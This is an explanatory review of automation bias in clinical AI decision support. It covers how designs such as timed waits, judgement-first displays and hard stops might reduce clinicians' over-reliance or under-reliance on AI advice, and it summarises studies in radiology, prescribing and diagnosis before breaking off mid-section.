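# Mandatory delays between AI advice and clinical action: automation bias and whether forced pauses help

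## Review delays, automation bias and how both are measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, alerts or predictions about a particular patient. Older forms warn a doctor that two drugs interact badly. Newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) to mark a suspected tumour on a scan or predict which patients are developing an infection. Clinicians sometimes follow the software even when it is wrong. Researchers use the term automation bias for the underlying tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants.

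A review delay is one proposed remedy for automation bias. The system holds the advice back for some seconds, hides it until the clinician has recorded a judgement, or prevents the clinician from accepting it immediately. The delay is meant to give the clinician time to think about the patient. Whether clinicians use it that way, and whether the thinking is worth the time, probably depends a good deal on the type of delay.

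### From an alert to an order

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, described one such case in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The flag triggered a protocol, and the charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to room the woman, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, so a large volume of fluid might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

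This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. The account does not establish whether the woman had sepsis. The flag may well have been correct and the fluids still wrong for her, in which case the mistake was made in going from the prediction to the protocol.

A designer could put a delay at several points in that sequence. The system could hold back the flag for a fixed time, or until a nurse has entered a first assessment. Once the flag appears, the system could keep the "accept" button inactive for a while. When someone orders fluids, the system could block the order until that person confirms that the patient is not on dialysis. Only this last delay prompts anyone to consider the patient's kidneys, though the others give someone time to find the catheter. All of them use up time that a patient with real sepsis may need. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in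 *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, list antibiotics and aggressive fluids within one hour among the treatments on which survival depends.

### The four designs

A timed wait withholds the AI's advice for a fixed period. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used one with laypeople choosing low-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in pictures of meals. Participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared 30 seconds later. A timed wait doesn't require the person to do anything during the interval, so a clinician could spend it studying the case or answering a text message.

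A judgement-first display hides the advice until the clinician has recorded a judgement. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tried this with veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs. The radiologists gave a likelihood and a yes or no for each of 33 possible findings, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's estimates and could revise their answers. The design requires an initial judgement but imposes no timed delay. Because every answer started at "no" and 0%, a radiologist could reveal the AI's estimates without entering anything, and the interface would record a judgement of no findings.

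With a minimum review time, the clinician can read the advice as soon as it appears but cannot accept it until some seconds have passed. Because the advice stays in view, the clinician may spend that time finding reasons to agree with it. The Hospitalist (2015) describes a similar delay in hospital software, where a dialog with a 2.5-second delay prompts the clinician to verify the patient's identity at the start of each ordering session.

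A hard stop is an alert that blocks an order until the clinician takes a further step, but definitions differ on how big that step must be. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies the term to any alert that requires a response, and uses "soft stop" for one that the prescriber can close without deciding anything. Feldman and colleagues use "soft stop" for an alert that usually requires an acknowledgement, and "hard stop" for one that the clinician either cannot get past or can get past only by doing something substantial, such as consulting a pharmacist. A box with the question "Are you sure?" and a "yes" button is therefore a hard stop under the North Carolina definition and a soft stop under Feldman's. The North Carolina definition is more convenient for comparing delays because it lets the size of the step vary.

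A timed wait and a minimum review time only delay the clinician's action, while a judgement-first display requires a judgement and lasts only as long as the clinician takes to give one. The effect of a hard stop depends on the step it requires. A single click takes a second and no thought, a typed reason requires some judgement, and a call to a pharmacist takes both time and judgement. Designers can also combine a delay with a required judgement, for instance by hiding the AI's marks until a radiologist has recorded a reading and 20 seconds have passed. Researchers who test a combined design cannot tell whether the delay or the judgement produced any effect they find.

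Cognitive forcing is the general term for any design that interrupts a decision to make the person reason before going on. Examples include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and advice that appears only on request. Buçinca and colleagues included a delay alone in this category as a hypothesis.

Radiology has its own terms for when the AI's marks appear. In concurrent reading, they are visible from the start. In second reading, the radiologist interprets the image unaided and then again with the marks, which becomes a judgement-first display if the software requires the first reading to be recorded. The order might matter because of anchoring, the pull of the first answer seen or given on the final answer. Advice shown at the start can anchor a clinician on the AI's answer, but recording a judgement first can anchor them on a bad guess that the AI would have corrected.

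### Automation bias and the errors it produces

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses an older definition of automation bias, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This best describes a clinician who never opens the chart. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on people discounting information that contradicts the machine, as when a clinician opens the chart, sees that it contradicts the software, and follows the software anyway.

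PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a nurse who noticed that the display on an automated dispensing cabinet did not match the medication record, but accepted the display. The patient received 300 mg of long-acting diltiazem, a heart drug, instead of 300 mg of Dilantin, an anti-seizure drug. Staff caught the error the next morning, when the patient had very low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat. The cabinet was older technology, not AI, but the case suggests that more time alone may not prevent such errors. The nurse had already seen the discrepancy, so a few more seconds might not have helped, but a requirement to resolve the mismatch might have.

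A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong, and the action can be withholding something. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, it meant leaving out a safe medicine because of a false alarm. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

Omission errors are harder to prevent with a delay. A minimum review time or hard stop that starts only when an alert appears will not start when the software misses the problem. A timed wait or a judgement-first display can cover those cases, but only if the system requires it for every patient, including those with nothing to find.

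### Four outcomes, and why one of them is not enough

Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The only other possible outcomes when a clinician receives advice are the two good ones, following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

Suppose an AI gives a yes-or-no diagnosis for 1,000 patients and is right about 900 of them. The table uses invented numbers to compare ordinary practice with two hypothetical delays.

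| Advice and response | No delay | Delay A | Delay B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, followed | 855 | 810 | 850 |
| Right, rejected (under-reliance) | 45 | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong, followed (over-reliance) | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong, rejected | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 105 | 130 | 90 |

Both delays cut over-reliance by a third, so a study that measured only over-reliance would show the same benefit for both. But delay A also doubles the number of right answers that clinicians reject, and it leaves 25 more patients with a wrong diagnosis than no delay at all, while delay B leaves 15 fewer. Rejecting right advice becomes a bigger problem when the AI is more accurate, because clinicians then have many more chances to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. Even the bottom row is a crude measure, since it leaves out how much each mistake harms the patient and how much time the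 delay takes. Where a case has more than two possible answers, a clinician can also reject the AI's wrong answer and choose a different wrong one.

The overall rate of agreement with the AI is an even worse guide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Over 300 cases, if those people follow the 200 right answers and correct the 100 wrong ones, they get every case right. If they follow all 100 wrong answers and only 100 of the right ones, they get a third of the cases right.

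The table also leaves out what each clinician would have decided alone. Someone who would have made the same mistake unaided lands in the "wrong, followed" row, although the AI did not change the decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore lay out all eight combinations of first judgement, advice and final decision. A stricter usage, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts, counts over-reliance only where a person started with the right answer and switched to the AI's wrong one. When person and AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI at all. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds this into a formula for the level of reliance:

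γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H)

Here a is the final decision, y_AI is the AI's recommendation and y_H is the human's. Reliance is the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation, given that the two recommendations differ.

Two other common measures also require people to make a judgement before they see the AI's advice. The switch fraction is how often people drop their initial answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move a numerical estimate towards the AI's. Someone who starts at 40%, sees advice of 80% and settles on 60% has moved half the distance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats both as descriptions of how people respond to advice, not of whether they respond correctly.

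Measuring a clinician's first judgement complicates research on delays. A researcher has to ask for that judgement before showing the advice, which is itself a judgement-first display, so a study that adds the question to a timed wait tests two delays at once. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first judgement before showing the advice. Researchers can avoid this by having people decide some cases with no advice. That gives an unaided error rate for the group, but not what any one person would have decided in a given case. The broad sense of over-reliance, following wrong advice whatever one would have done alone, needs no first judgement and so suits every design.

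*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between how clinicians feel about AI, whether they accept its recommendations and how well they perform with it. Whether clinicians like a delay may therefore be a poor guide to whether it improves their decisions.

### What each kind of study can show

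In a vignette experiment, participants make decisions about invented patients. Lyell and colleagues gave 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree nine scenarios in a simulated prescribing system. Each scenario contained one real prescribing error. In three the software caught the error, in three it missed the error and raised a false alarm about a safe drug, and in three it gave no help. Every student worked under all three conditions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the advice. It does not show how often such errors happen on a ward, because the researchers decided how often the software would fail. Results also depend on which patients are chosen. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* tested a triage program on vignettes of both common and rare diseases, in a mix unlike the one doctors meet, so its results do not translate directly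 into real-world accuracy.

A reader study uses real medical images for which the researchers have settled the right answer beforehand. For Fogliato and colleagues' X-rays, 10 to 13 radiologists independently labelled each image, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them reported it. The team then chose 40 images, favouring those on which the experts agreed least, to make anchoring easier to detect. This selection makes the size of the effect on ordinary films hard to judge. The AI in a reader study may also be simulated. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, discusses a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists saw suggestions that they wrongly believed came from a new AI product. Such a study measures how readers respond to what they believe is AI advice, and a deployed tool could have a different effect.

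A before-and-after study compares error rates in a working hospital before and after it switches a delay on. The study involves real patients and real time pressure, but other changes over the same months, such as new staff or another software update, could also affect the error rates. The outcome measure can also miss errors. Green and colleagues, who studied the identity dialog with the 2.5-second delay, counted orders that clinicians retracted and re-entered for a different patient. As The Hospitalist points out, this captures only the wrong-patient orders that somebody identified and corrected.

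A randomised trial controls for the background changes by randomly assigning clinicians to a delay or to ordinary practice over the same period. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes one by Adelman and colleagues, with three groups of clinicians in a large hospital system. One group saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to continue. Another had to re-enter the patient's initials, gender and age to reach the order screen, and a control group had no alert. Testing two levels of strictness gives some idea of how demanding a hard stop needs to be. But this trial, too, counted retracted and re-entered orders, so even with randomisation it missed errors that no one noticed.

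Who took part in a study matters as much as its method. In 20 of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review, the participants were lay users or crowd workers, who are paid small sums for online tasks. Such experiments can show that a design changes how people treat advice. But Fogliato and colleagues argue that experts may use AI differently because they may have deeply ingrained ways of making decisions. That is a reason to doubt that a 30-second wait affects a radiologist the same way it affects someone choosing a substitute for rice.

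## How often clinicians follow wrong AI advice and ignore right advice

Doctors follow wrong AI advice too, even after training in how to evaluate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 participants were registered physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The training covered what the models can do, how to write requests to them and how to evaluate their output critically.

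### A trial with planted errors

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary diagnostic resources. Twenty-two physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other 22 received versions in which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

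Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. Their rubric covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next diagnostic steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

The gap was somewhat larger for the physicians' first-choice diagnosis. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, the most accurate diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative 9 and a wrong one 0. The group given error-free AI advice scored 90.5% and the other group 76.1%, a gap of 18.3 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

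These scores are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If correct advice helped both groups equally, the 14-point gap comes entirely from the three flawed cases, a loss of about 28 points on each. This estimate is rough because a physician who spotted one planted error might also have started to distrust the correct advice. Scores also varied more in the group with flawed advice (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7), which would make sense if the errors ruined some answers without affecting others.

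Every physician in the trial could consult ChatGPT, so the trial can't show that physicians do worse with a flawed ChatGPT than with none. The 14 points are the difference between physicians whose advice was always right and physicians whose advice was wrong half the time, so some of the loss may come from the second group getting less correct advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the damage without preventing it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, another trial, tested an additional safeguard on 72 physicians with AI training.

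Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result shows the effect of wrong information in general. A physician who read the same mistaken diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might do just as badly, and nobody would call that automation bias. To test whether automation matters, the trial would need another group that received the same recommendations, errors included, under the name of a human consultant. If that group scored higher than the ChatGPT group, the difference would be due to automation, while equally low scores would mean the errors were just as harmful when attributed to a human. The trial also lacks an unaided score, which a group given no advice would provide.

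It isn't clear whether clinicians would follow wrong advice more often if they thought it came from AI or from a person. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. In two of them, clinicians with negative attitudes towards AI accepted advice more readily when they believed it came from a person, so a human label might make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive to them. The answer matters a good deal for whether "automation bias" is the right name, but less for a hospital considering a delay. The patient gets the wrong diagnosis either way, and a pause that leads the physician to check the case could catch a mistake from either source.

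### Comparisons with unaided decisions

A few studies include the doctors' unaided answers. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, general practitioners assessed skin lesions, saw fictitious AI advice and then answered again. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29. Yet the doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points.

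Doctors in the same study also ignored correct advice. In everyday cases where the advice was correct, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8% after doctors saw it. So about 26% of first answers were wrong, and half as many were still wrong after the doctors had seen the right answer. These figures apply to a judgement-first display, because the doctors gave a first answer before seeing the advice. Doctors who saw the advice from the start might have followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong.

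Jabbour and colleagues tested a larger group in a vignette trial on hospitalised patients, published in JAMA in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in Relation to Accurate Information and Tasks in Gynecologic Oncology* describes the trial as involving 457 clinicians, some of whom saw explanations with the AI's advice. Jackson and colleagues list it among the studies in which wrong advice lowered diagnostic performance, and among those in which explanations made no difference.

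Counting how often physicians agree with wrong AI advice can overstate how often they follow it, because some would have made the same mistake without seeing the advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians held simulated consultations by voice while an AI generated possible diagnoses in the background. When physicians could see a wrong AI suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 cases (57%). When the researchers hid the wrong suggestion, the first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 cases (40%).

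Without the hidden condition, physicians would have appeared to follow the AI's errors more than half the time. Most of those who did would probably have made the same mistake alone, perhaps because cases that mislead the AI tend to mislead doctors too. The remaining 16-point difference was not statistically significant. With about 50 cases on each side, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size, or found a difference that large by chance.

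### Wrong labels and contrary outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would correct for a bad AI once they saw how its patients fared. The study recruited physicians through the survey platform Prolific for two experiments. The first had 105 participants with an average of 13 years of experience, and the second had 118 with an average of 11.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

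The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Label: high sensitivity | Label: low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
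| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the average physician treated about ten fewer patients in the group with the unfavourable label. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the false label led to about five fewer recovered patients per physician. Oddly, the physicians judged the drug's effectiveness almost perfectly for that group and overestimated it for the other one.

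In the second experiment, which is more worrying, the average physician left about 25 patients untreated and would have seen about 18 of them recover. That should have raised doubts about the drug, yet the physicians gave it middling to good ratings. The label probably also affected what evidence they collected. They left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little to compare the treated ones with. Physicians who gave the drug to more of the "low sensitivity" patients also rated it as more effective for that group (a correlation of 0.57), though this can't show which caused which.

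The physicians were sensible to follow the label for the first few patients. They knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and weren't told whether the AI had passed any tests. Doctors also learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results can't fully separate bias from this kind of reasonable deference. The physicians' ratings are harder to defend, because they gave them after seeing all 60 outcomes.

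Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection also applies to these experiments, since no group saw the same labels from a human source. The team had already found the same pattern in anonymous internet users who were not explicitly told that an AI had made the classification. This suggests that a confident label from almost any source might have had much the same effect. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitudes towards AI nor how reliable they thought this AI was significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

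### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

When clinicians ignore correct advice, they can lose the benefit of an AI that performs better than most of them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers, and 33 were staff at a Vietnamese hospital group. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probability for each finding and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgement of five chest specialists.

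On the two main findings the team analysed, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's predictions brought the radiologists' own probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history improved their accuracy slightly.

The average was flat because gains on some cases offset losses on others. Radiologists did better with AI when it was confident that a finding was absent. They did worse with AI when its prediction fell in the uncertain middle range, or when they would have confidently ruled out the finding on their own.

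Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines two pieces of evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

The odds are the probability that the finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The AI likelihood ratio is how much more often the AI gives this prediction when the finding is present than when it is absent. Someone who weighs both pieces of evidence correctly has b = 1 and d = 1. If b is larger than d, the person gives the AI too much weight relative to their own judgement, which is automation bias in this model. If b is smaller than d, they give it too little, which the paper calls automation neglect. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88.

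Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 20% chance of being present, and the AI gives a prediction that is ten times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the correct probability is now 71%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would put it at about 35%.

Automation neglect alone can't explain why AI sometimes made radiologists worse, because people who merely discount good evidence still move in the right direction, just not far enough. The model therefore also assumes that radiologists mistakenly treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same X-ray. If the AI's prediction is based on a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, it may add nothing. The correct answer in the example would then still be 20%, and 35% would be too high.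 The same habits can therefore lead a radiologist to give the AI too little weight on one patient and too much on the next. A delay that only made radiologists more sceptical of AI would improve some of these decisions and worsen others.

The weights are averages for the 68 radiologists who read the same patients both with and without AI, and individuals differed. Overall, 48% of radiologists improved with AI. Lack of effort is probably not the explanation, since a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Ignorance of the tool probably isn't either, since the radiologists had seen data on its performance and 50 worked examples, and only 16% thought it inaccurate. The paper concludes that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the two better.

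Doctors may similarly underuse chatbots. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024), access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model alone did better than the physicians. This suggests that the physicians did not simply follow the model's advice.

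### Disagreement over lung clots in a working hospital system

Experiments last hours or weeks, but clinicians may change how they treat an AI after years of working with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed an American hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The data cover 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans, a little over half of them from after the AI was introduced. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area.

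Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate stayed roughly level. They disagreed with 2% to 3% of its negative results throughout.

The paper interprets the difference between flags and negative results as a sign that radiologists accept negative results more readily. That may be true, but clots are rare, so two competent readers working independently would also agree on most negative scans. The AI alone found a clot in 1.7% of all scans and the radiologist alone found one in 1.6%, so the two types of disagreement were almost equally common.

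The fall from 30% to 12% is harder to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave open whether radiologists learned that the flags were usually right or gradually stopped checking them. Radiologists could also have agreed more often because they feared liability for a missed clot. The software's interface improved over the period, and the mix of radiologists may have changed. Nobody can tell how many of the accepted flags were wrong, because the hospital records contain no independent verdict on each scan. An expert panel could re-read a sample of flagged scans from the first and second years. Radiologists who had learned would still be rejecting most of the wrong flags in the second year, while those who had stopped checking would be accepting more of them.

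Some of the AI flags that radiologists rejected may have been right. Among patients with a rejected flag who had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot in 31% of cases and agreed that there was none in 65%. But fewer than 4% of all patients had a second scan, probably the ones whose doctors were still worried about them, and a new clot can form in 30 days.

Radiologists also differed widely in how often they rejected the AI's flags. In the fifth year after the rollout, the median radiologist rejected none, while those who disagreed most rejected about half. Some of this spread must be chance, because a radiologist with the median workload would see only about seven flags a year. Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of flags and male radiologists 18.0%, and experience made no clear difference.

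The mouse-movement data are more useful for thinking about delays. Radiologists who moved the cursor over the AI's picture for about a quarter of flags agreed with the AI most, in 91% of cases. Those who did so for 8% of flags and those who did so for 45% both agreed in about 81% of cases. The paper suggests, plausibly, that the low-use group mostly bypassed the alerts while the high-use group inspected them and found reasons to disagree. A hospital that looked only at rejection rates could not tell these two groups apart, but a required review would probably affect them very differently.

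### Typical rates and why they vary

There is no single figure for how often clinicians follow wrong AI advice, partly because researchers have seldom measured it. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 33 measured how well clinicians performed with AI, but only two measured how often they agreed with wrong advice. By the review's count, wrong advice lowered performance in nine of the ten studies that examined its effect, one of the more consistent findings in this literature.

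In the same review, AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two. Explanations of the AI's reasoning improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and reduced it in two. Most of the 45 studies concerned diagnosis, usually from images, and only three involved language models. Only two took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used a simulated AI.

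In the two studies above that recorded unaided answers, wrong advice lowered the general practitioners' diagnostic accuracy by 24 points and raised the rate of matching wrong diagnoses in the simulated consultations by 16 points. Wrong advice may therefore change a doctor's answer for the worse in about one case in five, but that is a guess from two small studies, one of which did not reach statistical significance. There is even less evidence about right advice, though the general practitioners' results suggest that it leaves perhaps half of a doctor's mistakes uncorrected.

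Some experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports results from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, a gap of about 60 points. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, a gap of about 37 points. These gaps compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so they include both the harm of wrong advice and the lost benefit of right advice.

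The design of that experiment probably also encouraged trust. The AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. A clinician who has just seen ten correct suggestions in a row has good reason to rely on the AI. The same may apply to a hospital tool that has worked well for months, although its errors would normally be rarer than 12 in 40. Clinicians may also treat a tool that is wrong half the time differently from one that is wrong once a month.

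Experience affects reliance more clearly than it affects performance. Of the ten studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed on this question, five found that experts agreed with AI less often than non-experts, and five found no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. Agreeing less often helps experts avoid the AI's mistakes but also leads them to reject some correct advice. Whether this improves their performance overall depends on how accurate they are compared with the AI, which may be why studies of performance have mixed results.

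Presentation also affects how clinicians use AI advice. In one study, clinicians agreed more with advice that told them what to do than with advice that neutrally described the patient. In another, showing the AI's level of certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when that certainty was high. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes physicians deferring more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement.

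Clinicians may also be more independent at work than in experiments. Jackson and colleagues cite two deployed systems, one for preventing blood clots in hospitalised children and one for triage in emergency departments. In both, clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which a classifier could hardly distinguish notes written by physicians with a chatbot's help from notes written without it. The paper presents this as strong evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot's assessments. It is weaker evidence about whether the chatbot influenced them, because the notes could look alike if it mostly suggested what the physicians would have written anyway.

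Time pressure is another possible reason for the variation, and the one most relevant to a delay. One study in the review by Jackson and colleagues limited how long clinicians had for each diagnosis. The limit made clinicians less accurate when they worked without AI, but those with AI relied on its advice and did as well as clinicians with no time limit. The AI's advice was good enough to make up for the lost time, but the same reliance on a worse AI would have reduced their accuracy. In the pulmonary embolism records, radiologists rejected 18.5% of the AI's flags on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

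## Why clinicians miss AI errors, and which causes a pause could reach

Time pressure is only one reason clinicians miss an AI's mistakes. They may also search less carefully when the AI has marked nothing, stay too close to the first answer they see, open the right reference page without taking it in, or not know enough to recognise the mistake. A pause could plausibly help with some of these causes but not others, and its effect depends largely on whether it comes before or after the advice.

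### Searching less when the AI marks nothing

The most direct evidence on search comes from an eye-tracking experiment in breast screening. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpret 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, the readers interpreted the same cases with a commercial AI tool that outlined suspicious regions and scored each one out of 100. The team deliberately chose a set with many AI mistakes, including 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms.

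On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%, or from ten cancers to five or six. They also fixated less often, at 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the team's explanation that "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" led to the undetected cancers.

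The change in gaze looks too small to explain all of that drop. It amounts to less than one fixation over 25 seconds, the median reading time for cases with no AI marks. Some readers may have looked at the cancer, noticed that the AI had not marked it, and decided it was harmless. Those readers might have done better by recording an opinion before seeing the AI's marks, while readers who never looked at the right spot needed to search more.

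The false alarms did not mislead the readers in the way that automation bias would suggest. On those 14 cases, median specificity (the share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which the AI made three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when they worked alone, and only two did with the AI. Perhaps they found the low scores reassuring. Fixations on the false-alarm cases were also slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds against 0.56. (AuntMinnie gives these figures for the missed cancers, but the team's own abstract gives them for the false alarms.)

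Both results could also have occurred if the readers simply became more reluctant to recall women in the second round. They would then have caught fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, whatever the AI showed. The study can't rule this out because everyone read without AI first and no group read twice without AI. But the readers' gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, which is hard to explain by a general change of habit. The researchers call the study a pilot, and the readers had little experience working with AI.

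Searching less of an image is not always harmful. Jessie Gommers of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms. With AI, the radiologists spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Hall (2025) reports no change in sensitivity, specificity or reading time, and a 4% improvement in AUC, a measure of how well readers separate cancers from normal images. If an AI is usually right, it makes sense for a radiologist to look where it points. The risk is that the radiologist will also overlook the cancers the AI misses. These made up 14 of the 40 cancers in Taib and colleagues' set, but would normally be much rarer.

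Something similar may happen in prescribing. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial on software that screens medication orders, warns that staff may take the absence of an alert to mean that an order is correct.

A judgement-first display seems well suited to this problem because the reader must search the image before seeing the AI's marks. A timed wait might also work if the reader spends it searching. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's output. Pesapane also warns that people cannot feel automation bias the way they feel fatigue. If so, departments may do better to build this order into the software than to rely on self-discipline.

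A delay after the marks appear is less promising. In Taib and colleagues' study, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. This suggests that readers already spend extra time on the marks, and a minimum review time might only add to that time. On a mammogram with no marks, readers would have no advice to review.

### Time pressure and anchoring

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains anchoring as a trade-off between time and accuracy. People start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it until they reach one that seems plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so they tend to stop too soon, and probably even sooner when hurried. On this view, extra time should help even when the AI's answer is already visible. Extra time did reduce anchoring among paid online workers, but in a second experiment, several ways of dividing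 the available time led to roughly the same overall performance.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 images were tumour cells, first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

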